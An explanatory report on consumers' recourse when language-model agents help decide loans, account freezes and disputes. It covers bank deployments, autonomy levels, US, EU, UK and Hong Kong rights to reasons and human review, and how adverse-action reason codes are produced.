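# Recourse for people affected by language model agents in consumer finance

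## What agents do in lending and account servicing, and what recourse means

Recourse in consumer finance is any way a person can get an adverse decision changed. For example, a refused applicant might get the loan, a customer might regain access to a frozen account, or a bank might reopen a payment dispute it had rejected and refund the money. Lenders have automated parts of these decisions for decades with fixed rules and credit scores, and they are now giving some of the work to language model agents. These are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps and use tools, for example to read a file, query a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment) or change an account. In the consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates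 national financial authorities, emphasizes in its definition that such systems often make decisions and act with limited human oversight.

Lending covers everything from the application to setting the loan's terms. Servicing begins once an account is open and covers taking payments, handling disputes, watching for fraud and dealing with borrowers who fall behind.

### One application, from documents to refusal

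Suppose a self-employed courier asks a lender for a car loan. The lender has a fixed rule that monthly debt payments, including the new loan, may not exceed 40% of monthly income. Anyone can check the result by hand, and the same figures always give the same answer. The lender also uses a credit score, which estimates the chance that a borrower will fall behind on payments. A statistical model computes the score from a set list of inputs, mostly past borrowing and repayment. The same inputs give the same score as long as the lender doesn't change the model.

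A lender's rules and scoring model need a single figure for income. Until recently, a clerk or an underwriter, the employee who assesses loan applications, worked it out from the applicant's documents. An agent can now do this. When a courier applies for a loan, for example, the agent reads the application, finds that a page of the tax return is missing and emails the courier for it. It goes through six months of bank deposits and works out which ones are earnings. It then queries the credit bureau, runs the scoring model, compares the results with the lender's policy and writes a summary recommending that the lender refuse the loan.

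Suppose two firms pay the courier, one of them through a payment app, and the agent's only mistake is to treat the app deposits as transfers from the courier's own savings. It counts $3,200 of monthly income instead of $4,000. Debt payments, including the new loan, come to $1,440 a month. That is 36% of the true income, which is within the limit, but the agent calculates 45% and the loan is refused. The refusal is wrong even though the score was accurate and the rule worked as written.

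Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, makes much the same distinction between the tools. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, an interview with Mills (2026), he recommended fixed rules where an answer must be deterministic and agents where information needs interpreting, such as financial data scattered across documents. He has a product to sell, but the failure he fears most is the one in the courier's case, an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right".

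An agent's mistake is also harder to trace than a wrong score. According to Han (2026) in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, an agent differs from a language model that only answers prompts in that it breaks a goal into tasks, calls outside tools and data, carries information from one step to the next, and revises its plan as it goes. The steps that lead to a refusal can therefore differ from one applicant to another. Where several agents share the work, details can also be lost when one passes its summary to the next.

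The usual design keeps the older tools in place behind the agent. In *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026), a proposal from the consultancy BCG, an agent condenses identity checks, sanctions screening, fraud signals and bureau data into a risk summary. Conventional models still assess credit risk and affordability, and a person examines the evaluations before the bank approves or declines. This arrangement is cautious, but it would not necessarily help the courier, because a person who reads only the summary sees an income of $3,200.

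### Four levels of authority

Han describes four levels of how much an agent may do alone. The examples below adapt Han's to credit and anti-money-laundering work, and state the refusals and freezes explicitly.

| Level | Lending | Account servicing |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves the applicant's credit data for an underwriter | Gathers evidence about an account after a money-laundering alert |
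| Recommend | Proposes terms or a refusal; the underwriter decides | Proposes clearing the alert or pursuing it; an investigator decides |
| Act with approval | Issues the terms or the refusal once an underwriter signs off | Closes or escalates the alert once an investigator signs off |
| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Monitors accounts and acts on what it finds, for example by freezing one |

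The safeguard at the third level is human approval, which means that a person signs off on the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board's draft uses the industry term for this, "human-in-the-loop", and defines it as human approval of all decisions made by AI.

A single system can have different levels of autonomy for different outcomes. A lender might let an agent approve loans on its own but send every refusal to an underwriter, or let it clear fraud alerts on its own but leave account freezes to staff. The level that matters to the affected person is the one that applies to the bad outcome, and an announcement of "automated lending" does not specify it.

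A low level does not rule out a wrong refusal either. Even if the courier's agent had been at the lowest level and only prepared the file, the error would still have affected the decision if the underwriter had accepted the income figure without checking it. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or through rubber-stamping, which is confirming a machine's output without forming an independent judgement of the case. The Financial Stability Board suggests that institutions look into cases where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This is a reasonable warning sign, but staff would also approve a very accurate agent's recommendations unchanged, so institutions have to check the decisions themselves to tell the difference.

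### What banks have agents doing in late 2026

The clearest confirmed use of agents in consumer lending is at the Canadian bank TD. TD (2026) announced in May that agents now prepare applications for mortgages and home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. The agents classify the client's documents, extract the key information, calculate income, check the figures against some of the bank's policies and look for discrepancies. Crosman (2026) reports in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that the system also gathers missing documents. Underwriters receive a summary memo. TD says this stage now takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours, and that the results are more accurate, but its announcement gives no error rate. This counts as assistance on Han's scale, though the courier's application went wrong at the same step. TD plans to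 introduce agents at every stage from the client's first documents to the release of funds.

BMO, another Canadian bank, divides the work the same way. Its *Team augmentation* describes a tool called Aura that drafts commentary for underwriters, who review it and make the final decisions. In the United States, First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of government-backed small-business loans, and work that took eight to ten hours now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

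In account servicing, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes an unnamed international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. Fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live, but the FSB does not describe anyone reviewing each payment that a live rule then stops.

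Allica, a British bank for small and medium-sized businesses, has gone further. Its agent takes a loan request sent by email, checks that it is complete, writes back about any gaps, analyses the contents, calls the bank's separate decisioning engine and emails the decision. *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (nocash.ro, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the bank's chief executive, Richard Davies, described the process as having "no human in the loop" from start to finish. In May 2026 the system was live with two broker firms and covered about 10% of the applications that reached the bank by email. Half of those cases went through end to end, in 12 minutes on average. Davies did not say how many were approved or refused, and the bank may well send likely refusals to staff. Allica is more cautious with coding agents. Its *Scaling AI at Allica*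 requires explicit human confirmation before a coding agent runs a command that changes infrastructure or data.

More uses are at the pilot or planning stage. PYMNTS reports that Customers Bank, a US lender, used AI in a pilot to close selected commercial loans in seven days, compared with a typical 30 to 60. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) found that Lloyds was piloting a money-management tool with staff and Starling was planning a pilot of one that would set up customers' standing orders. NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints. NatWest's test bears most directly on recourse, because customers often first object to a decision by complaining, and the way an agent presents a complaint to staff affects what they look at.

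Claims from vendors and lenders need more careful reading. The co-founder of MNT-Halan, an Egyptian lender, writes that the company has automated more than half of its loan approvals, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI*. But the system he describes is a scoring engine, and his figure doesn't cover refusals. Han says agents that price an applicant's risk and issue credit terms are spreading fast, but the firms named alongside this claim, JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard, use agents for wealth management and for making purchases. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* places early lending agents mostly in middle- and back-office work, and the Financial Stability Board likewise finds banks more cautious about core front-office decisions.

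There are no documented cases in which an agent refuses a consumer's loan or freezes a consumer's account without human approval. There is one possible case in business lending, at Allica, if its automatic decisions include refusals. Both counts are based on what firms have chosen to publicise, and few banks would advertise that a machine turns people away without human approval, so the true numbers may well be higher.

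Several banks already use conventional machine-learning models to approve or decline credit card and car loan applications, according to the Financial Stability Board. An applicant refused by a machine in 2026 is therefore more likely to have been refused by a scoring model than by an agent. If an agent that only assists passes the income figure it produced to a model that declines applications on its own, the applicant is refused without any person looking at the decision, even though the agent doesn't have the top level of authority in Han's sense.

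### The decisions that hurt people

Refusing a loan is the most familiar harmful decision, and the one most research has studied. A lender can also grant the loan on worse terms, such as a higher rate or a smaller amount, or cut the limit on an existing credit card. In servicing, a bank can freeze or close an account, reject a payment dispute, or deny a hardship plan, which lowers or postpones payments for a borrower in difficulty.

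*AI in Financial Services* (2026), an overview by the US law firm Venable, finds some kind of AI in or near most lending and servicing tasks. Lenders use machine learning to judge creditworthiness, set prices and fix credit limits. Servicers use AI to screen borrowers for loan modifications and to predict disputes. Wrong fraud flags can block payments or lock people out of their money. Some of these harms are more urgent than others. A rejected applicant can apply to another lender next week, but someone with a frozen account may be unable to pay the rent tomorrow, and a correction a month later repairs only part of the damage.

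US credit law calls several of these decisions adverse action, which means refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms. A creditor that takes adverse action must disclose its principal reasons, meaning the specific factors that contributed most to the decision. Rejecting a payment dispute is not adverse action and is covered by other rules.

### Recourse, approval and review

Recourse takes two forms, and the courier's case shows why a lender must not confuse them. Actionable recourse means changes a person can make that would lead to a different decision next time. Contestation means showing that a decision was wrong and having it reversed.

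At the agent's income figure of $3,200, the 40% limit allows $1,280 of monthly debt payments, so a lender could tell the courier to pay off debts costing $160 a month and apply again. This advice would work, but the courier would be spending money to meet a limit they already meet. The courier instead needs to contest the decision, which requires evidence that the app deposits are wages and someone at the lender with the power to act on it.

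Both forms depend on what the lender says about its reasons. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible reason. "Limited credit history" would be plausible for a self-employed applicant but false here. "Debt payments too high for income" correctly describes the rule, but it omits the deposits that the agent left out, and without them the courier has little to dispute. An explanation has a separate property, recourse validity, if changing what it cites, without changing the request, can reverse the decision. A letter that cites only the size of the loan lacks this property, because the applicant would have to ask for a different loan.

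Human review means that a person re-examines a decision after it has been made, usually because the affected person objects. Human approval happens before the decision takes effect, and the applicant normally has no part in it. The approver works from the file the agent assembled. A reviewer can also use new evidence, such as the courier's contract with the second firm, but only if the lender asks for it, passes it on and lets the reviewer change the decision. The Financial Stability Board also distinguishes the two. It uses the term "contestability" for mechanisms of human appeal and redress, and gives the example of a customer who appeals an AI-enabled loan denial.

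A bank can have a person at every stage and still offer no recourse if the second person to look at a case reads the same summary as the first. The usual measure of review is the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that are reversed. A low rate could mean that the lender seldom errs or that its reviewers rubber-stamp decisions. A more direct test is whether someone who has been refused can get a wrong decision reversed soon enough for the reversal to be useful.

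## Which decisions carry a right to reasons, correction or human review

The courier in the car-loan case can prove the missing income with a contract and six months of payments. Whether the lender has to consider that proof depends on the country, the kind of decision and, in some places, how much of it was automated. A right to reasons helps the courier find the mistake and a right of correction covers wrong data, but neither obliges the lender to decide again. The courier needs a right to human review, or an outside body with power over the lender, to get a new decision.

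Individuals have these general rights under US federal law, EU law and UK law. US states and EU member states sometimes add others.

| Decision | Where | Reasons | Correction of data | Human review | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or card refused | US | Yes | Credit bureau files only | No | Court; regulators take complaints |
| | EU | On request, if the credit assessment used automated processing | Any personal data | On the same condition | Data protection authority, dispute body, court |
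| | UK | Limited; fuller in the reply to a complaint | Any personal data | If no person was meaningfully involved | Financial Ombudsman Service, data regulator, court |
| Bank account frozen or closed | US | No general right | Credit bureau files only | No | Court in some cases; regulators take complaints |
| | EU | Usually, unless crime or security rules forbid it | Any personal data | If the decision was solely automated | As for loans |
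| | UK | Usually for closures; banks often withhold them for freezes | Any personal data | If no person was meaningfully involved | As for loans |
| Payment dispute rejected | US | Yes, for most card and electronic payments | Through the dispute itself | No | Court; regulators take complaints |
| | EU | In the reply to a complaint | Any personal data | If the decision was solely automated | As for loans |
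| | UK | In the reply to a complaint | Any personal data | If no person was meaningfully involved | As for loans |
| Hardship plan refused | US | Mainly for mortgages | Credit bureau files only | Appeal for some mortgages | Regulators take complaints |
| | EU | No general right | Any personal data | If the decision was solely automated | As for loans |
| | UK | In the reply to a complaint | Any personal data | If no person was meaningfully involved | As for loans |

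### Reasons without a second look in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against credit discrimination, requires a creditor to tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The Act also covers business credit, so it protects the courier even if the car is for deliveries. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a nonprofit that represents low-income consumers, told members of the House Financial Services Committee in August that the duty applies in full when a creditor uses AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, had published guidance making the same point but withdrew it along with many other guidance documents. The underlying rule has not changed.

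After giving its reasons, the creditor has no further duty to the applicant. Some card issuers will reconsider a refusal if the applicant phones, but they do so by choice.

The right of correction under the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a consumer dispute an error in a credit bureau's file and requires the bureau to investigate. The courier's file is accurate, but the lender misread the courier's bank deposits, which the bureau has never held. The courier therefore has no legal procedure for showing the lender that the income figure is wrong.

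Bank account holders have even weaker rights. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a bank that closes or restricts an account to notify the customer only if it used a consumer report. The notice names the reporting agency but need not give the reasons. Even this duty is hard to enforce, because many courts have held that consumers cannot sue over missing or faulty notices, which the Federal Reserve listed among the top consumer compliance violations of 2022.

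Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, excludes from its definition of adverse action anything a creditor does about an account because the borrower is in default or behind on it. A card issuer therefore does not have to explain why it refused a hardship plan to someone who has missed two payments. Separate rules for mortgage servicers give borrowers a right of appeal in some cases.

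### What the 2026 change to Regulation B removed

In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule ending liability for disparate impact under Regulation B from 21 July 2026. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group, such as people of one race or national origin, more than others. The old text, from 1977, let applicants challenge such a practice without proving intent to discriminate. The creditor could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful method would not meet equally well.

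Suppose the courier's lender has an agent that routinely excludes income paid through apps, and that most of the people affected share a national origin. Before July, they could have argued under Regulation B that the effect alone was unlawful. Now they would have to show that the lender meant to treat them differently. The rule still imposes liability for proxies, which are neutral criteria that a creditor designs or applies to disadvantage a protected group. But intent is hard to prove when nobody chose the criterion and the pattern came from a model's analysis of thousands of bank statements.

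Applicants may still have other grounds for a disparate impact claim. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), written for creditors, points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows these claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. Many large states allow similar claims under their own laws. An applicant can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading of it. That argument is easier to make now that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. But according to Venable, no federal appeals court appears to have squarely decided that the Act covers disparate impact, and a 2005 decision only assumed that it did.

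The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has sued in the federal court in Washington to have the rule struck down, so the rule may not survive. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Alliance argues, among other things, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did not answer them adequately. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

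The CFPB left the requirements on adverse action notices and record-keeping as they were, so an individual applicant still gets reasons. The change mostly affects whether anyone can challenge a pattern of refusals, and it may also make such a pattern less likely to be found. Venable expects some lenders outside housing to test less for disparate impact, partly to avoid producing analyses that could be used against them in court.

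### Colorado and California

The US has come closest to a general right to human review in state law. Colorado's 2024 AI law counted lending as a "consequential decision". It would have given people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the law to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that keeps versions of these rights and is due to start on 1 January 2027. Lenders in Colorado should base their designs on the final text, including any special treatment of firms that already follow federal credit rules.

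California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and they count lending as a significant decision. A business must notify people before using such technology, explain on request how it used the technology, and let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision.

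These rules rarely help a refused borrower, though. California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. The exemption applies to most of what a lender collects to decide on a consumer loan. The federal law covers only products for personal, family or household use, so the courier might have more rights in California when borrowing for the delivery business than when borrowing for a family car.

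### The European Union's route through data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates decisions by how they are made rather than by product. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

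The word "solely" is a weak point, since a lender can add a human signature to an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither firm would have owed her an explanation, because the bureau would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

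The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only makes recommendations. If underwriters nearly always follow the agent's summary, an applicant can argue that the summary was the decision. This argument is untested for language model agents. It is stronger when the agent recommends refusal than when it supplies an income figure, which is one input among several.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information firm, found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.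 The firm could not refuse outright by claiming trade secrets, but it could submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to present automated decisions as permitted under the listed conditions rather than forbidden with exceptions. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would settle the point in favour of lenders, who now risk losing on it because a human underwriter can always assess a loan. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree to the proposal, and the original text applies until they adopt it.

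### The Consumer Credit Directive

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, contains the right that best fits the courier's problem. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can request human intervention from the lender. This entitles them to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, to give their own view, and to have both the assessment and the credit decision reviewed. If the lender refuses the application, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

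Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive does not limit its right to decisions based solely on automated processing. An agent that extracts income from bank statements processes personal data automatically, so the right still applies if an underwriter signs off on the decision. This makes it much harder to avoid than the right in Article 22. Member states must also give consumers access to out-of-court dispute resolution.

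The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have a separate directive. It protects only people borrowing for purposes outside their trade, so a courier who borrows to buy a car for deliveries would have to rely on the GDPR instead. It sets no deadline for the review and does not require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision.

A directive also takes effect through national law. France adopted its legislation in September 2025, to apply from the common date, but several states missed the 20 November 2025 deadline for adopting theirs. An applicant in a late state generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the applicant may be able to claim damages from the state, but that is a slow remedy.

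### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. This is a duty on firms, and a refused applicant cannot use it to demand a review.

Article 86 lets an applicant who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't entitle them to have the decision reviewed or reversed. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in ordinary consumer credit the directive will mostly apply instead.

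The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move them to 2 December 2027 for credit systems. Article 86 is in a chapter that kept the August 2026 date, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which is among the postponed rules. A lender could therefore argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until late 2027.

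The EU AI Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit category. An EU customer whose account an agent freezes on suspicion of fraud must therefore rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and payments law.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, firms have been able to make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, including their own legitimate interests, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still inform the person about the decision, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it.

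These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An underwriter's glance at an agent's memo may or may not count as meaningful involvement, so the legal tests matter to anyone setting up a review. The new text explicitly states that a token signature is not enough.

When a lender refuses credit, UK law gives the applicant a weaker right to reasons than US law does. If information from a credit bureau led to the refusal, the lender must say so and name the bureau, but it has no general duty to list its principal reasons. The complaints system partly makes up for this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, requires firms to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, and to give reasons if they reject one. A dissatisfied customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service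 free of charge, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman does not usually replace a lender's commercial judgement with its own, but it can more easily correct a clear error such as a miscounted income.

The courier's best route in Britain may therefore be an ordinary complaint, which doesn't require proof of how much of the decision a machine made. But its success depends on the handler looking beyond the agent's summary, and NatWest's test of agents that analyse complaints shows that a machine may soon influence that stage too.

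The government has not proposed separate rules for agents. In January 2026, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore answered a peer's question about agentic AI in banks by saying that the FCA governs the treatment of customers and pointing to existing consumer protections and regulatory standards (Parallel Parliament, *Banks*, 2026).

### Hong Kong's discussion paper

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has gone further than most regulators in considering agents specifically. HKMA (2024) told banks to keep a person in control of decisions in the early stage of using customer-facing generative AI. Banks have since moved on to agents. 卢 (2026) reports in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that more than 60% of the uses tested in the second round of the HKMA's generative AI trials explored agents. The article also reports that the HKMA published a framework on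 accountability, resilience and trust in October 2026.

The authority followed this with its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. The paper proposes that banks tell customers about their use of agents, offer human assistance and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make agents' actions traceable. These preliminary views create no obligations, and customers cannot rely on them. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) found that the industry welcomed the paper, though smaller banks could struggle with model governance. The HKMA has been blunt about responsibility, though. *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (The Standard, 2026) reports a warning from Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, that the HKMA will never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a failure of internal controls.

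A response to the paper shows that a right to human review can leave an applicant without the reason for a bank's rule. In Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, imagines a loan applicant with a salary and a monthly retainer. In one version, the agent mistakes the retainer for transfers between the applicant's own accounts, much as the courier's agent did, and a reviewer corrects the error from ordinary bank records. In the other, the agent correctly applies the bank's rule, which excludes any retainer that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice. Hers requires 30. She accepts the arithmetic but asks why the rule counts her regular retainer income as zero. The reviewer can confirm the calculation but doesn't know the answer.

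The example is fictional, and Thornhill reports no trial with real customers or banks. It is still useful for designing a review, because most of the rights in the table help with the first version. A lender may have to explain that it applied a rule, but it seldom has to justify the rule to the person it excluded. Thornhill proposes that the bank record an objection to a policy as unresolved until someone with authority over the policy answers it, even while the refusal stands.

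### Terms set by model suppliers

Some lenders have a contractual duty to involve a person, whatever their local law requires. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. Google's prohibited use policy bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in finance and similar fields, unless a person supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to check loan approvals and judgements of creditworthiness before they become final, but only when the model's output reaches consumers directly. It is debatable whether this covers an agent that writes only for the lender's own underwriters.

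These policies mostly require human approval, so they give the applicant no chance to object. The applicant is not a party to the contract and normally can't enforce it. The supplier may never learn of a breach because it can't see what the lender does with the output. A lender that runs a freely licensed model on its own computers may not be bound by any such term. The policies do give a lender's compliance staff a reason to insist on approval, and a supplier could cut off a lender that ignored the policies.

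### Should the United States add a right to contest?

The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to require notice, specific reasons and a right to dispute for adverse decisions in every major area of finance and housing. It also wants consumers to know when a creditor has used an AI model against them. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* supports the case for notice with a survey of more than 4,000 US adults, two-thirds of whom did not realise that AI was already making financial decisions about them. People who don't know this are unlikely to suspect the kind of mistake that AI makes.

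The advocates' best argument concerns bank accounts, where mistakes do the most harm and people have the least legal recourse. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people over accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, largely because of an automated fraud filter. Many of those customers could have cleared up the matter quickly if the bank had told them what looked suspicious and listened to their answers. The National Consumer Law Center accepts that banks must sometimes freeze an account before they are sure, but argues that a bank that acts fast on imperfect information needs an equally fast way to undo the action.

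It supports this with figures from the Bank Policy Institute, a banking group. In a sample of the largest banks, about 16 million alerts about possible financial crime led to some 640,000 reports to the authorities, and law enforcement responded to a median of 4% of those reports. The institute concluded that 90–95% of the people reported were probably innocent, which goes too far because investigators may use a report without replying to the bank. The number of alerts is better evidence. Banks reported roughly one alert in 25, so a bank that froze accounts on alerts alone would mostly freeze the accounts of people it would not go on to report.

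Lenders and their trade associations, such as the American Bankers Association, argue that existing duties are technology-neutral and already apply to AI. The advocates agree, including Consumer Reports, which says that consumer protection law fully covers AI. The lenders' strongest point follows from this. If a right depended on the use of AI, two applicants refused because of the same mistake would have different remedies if a clerk misread one file and an agent misread the other. Firms and courts would then argue over what counts as AI instead of whether the refusal was right. Lenders can also argue that a refused borrower can apply elsewhere, that other borrowers would pay for reviews of every contested refusal, and that explaining a fraud alert in detail would teach criminals how to avoid the next one.

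These are good reasons not to tie a right to AI, but they don't show that the existing duties are enough. Those duties require a lender to describe its decision accurately, which it can do even when the decision is wrong. Supervision of banks' models doesn't fill the gap because, as Consumer Reports argues, it tests whether a model is safe for the institution, not whether it treated a customer correctly. Applying to another lender may not help if its agent interprets the same deposits in the same way.

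The Electronic Fund Transfer Act already gives US consumers a procedure, with deadlines, for contesting errors in many electronic payments, whether a person or a program made the mistake. The National Consumer Law Center argues that the procedure should also apply when a frozen account stops a customer from making a payment, because the bank has then wrongly transferred zero instead of the amount requested. Banks and payment apps seem to reject that reading. Extending the same approach to credit would meet the lenders' objection about AI. It would also require the courier's lender to investigate the income figure and answer by a set date, which US law does not now do. The objections about cost and fraud would remain, but they bear more on how detailed the lender's answer must be than on whether it has to investigate.

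## Recording the decision and giving its true reasons

The refused courier's best hope under US law is that the lender's reasons will help uncover the $800 a month that the agent left out. Regulators wrote the duty to give reasons with clerks and scorecards in mind. With those, a lender can look up what counted against an applicant. When an agent reads a file and decides, the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its decision, and the lender may have no way to check later.

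### What a US lender must send, and when

Regulation B requires a creditor to give notice when it takes adverse action on an application or an existing account. Closing one customer's card account counts as adverse action, but changing the terms for a whole class of accounts or declining a card payment at checkout on suspicion of fraud does not.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. For an existing account, the 30 days run from the adverse action. An application is complete once the creditor has all the information it normally considers, and the creditor must make a reasonable effort to collect that information. Because a page is missing from the courier's tax return, the lender can refuse the application as incomplete, or it can write to ask for the page and set a reasonable deadline.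 But if it already has enough to decide and refuses for some other reason, it can't give incompleteness as the reason.

The notice of refusal is normally in writing. It states the action taken, the creditor's name and address, the applicant's protection against discrimination and the federal agency that supervises the creditor. It must also give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant has to ask, the creditor has another 30 days to answer. Even an applicant who asks on the day the notice arrives could therefore wait about 60 days after completing the application to learn the reasons. When the applicant is a business with revenue of $1 million or less, the creditor may give the refusal by phone and mention the right to reasons only on the application form.

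To count as specific principal reasons, they must do more than cite the lender's internal policies or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, adds several points:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
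- The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
- If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must disclose that fact.

The wording of these points stayed the same when Regulation B changed in July 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*).

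Most lenders work from a sample form. Form C-1 in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of common reasons, including "Unable to verify income" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", followed by a space for any other reason. If no box matches the lender's real reason, the lender must write it in, because ticking the closest box doesn't satisfy the rule.

The courier's lender would tick "Excessive obligations in relation to income". That reason is accurate but hides the mistake, and the lender has no duty to disclose the income figure it used. A more useful notice would add, "We counted monthly income of $3,200 and excluded $800 a month in payments from the app." The agent has already produced both numbers, and Regulation B does not stop the lender from sending them.

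A separate disclosure can mislead applicants about why they were refused. If the lender used a credit score in refusing the loan, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries are among them. Those factors explain the score and don't replace the reasons for the refusal. A courier whose score was good enough could receive a list headed by "short credit history" and spend a year trying to fix something that did not cause the refusal.

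### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard gives points for each of a fixed list of factors and adds them up. Suppose a card issuer awards up to 60 points for credit use (the share of their credit limits that applicants have borrowed), up to 40 for the age of their accounts, and up to 30 for recent inquiries (applications for credit). An applicant gets 20, 30 and 25, for a total of 75. The pass mark is 90, so the issuer refuses the application.

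The simplest way to find the reasons is to subtract the applicant's score on each factor from the maximum for that factor. The applicant lost 40 points on credit use, 10 on account age and 5 on inquiries, so credit use comes first in the notice. Lenders attach a standard phrase, called a reason code, to each factor, and software prints the codes in order of points lost.

The commentary describes two slightly different methods, which compare the applicant with an average instead of the maximum. It also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. The averages below are invented too.

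| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from the average of applicants who barely passed | Shortfall from the average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 40 (of 60) | 5 (average 25) | 22 (average 42) |
| Account age | 30 | 10 (of 40) | 8 (average 38) | 3 (average 33) |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 5 (of 30) | 3 (average 28) | 1 (average 26) |

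This applicant did worst on account age compared with applicants who barely passed, but credit use was the bigger problem compared with the average of all applicants. An issuer could lawfully list either factor first, so even a scorecard doesn't give a single correct ranking of the factors. But every ranking comes from the same recorded points, and anyone with the scorecard can check it.
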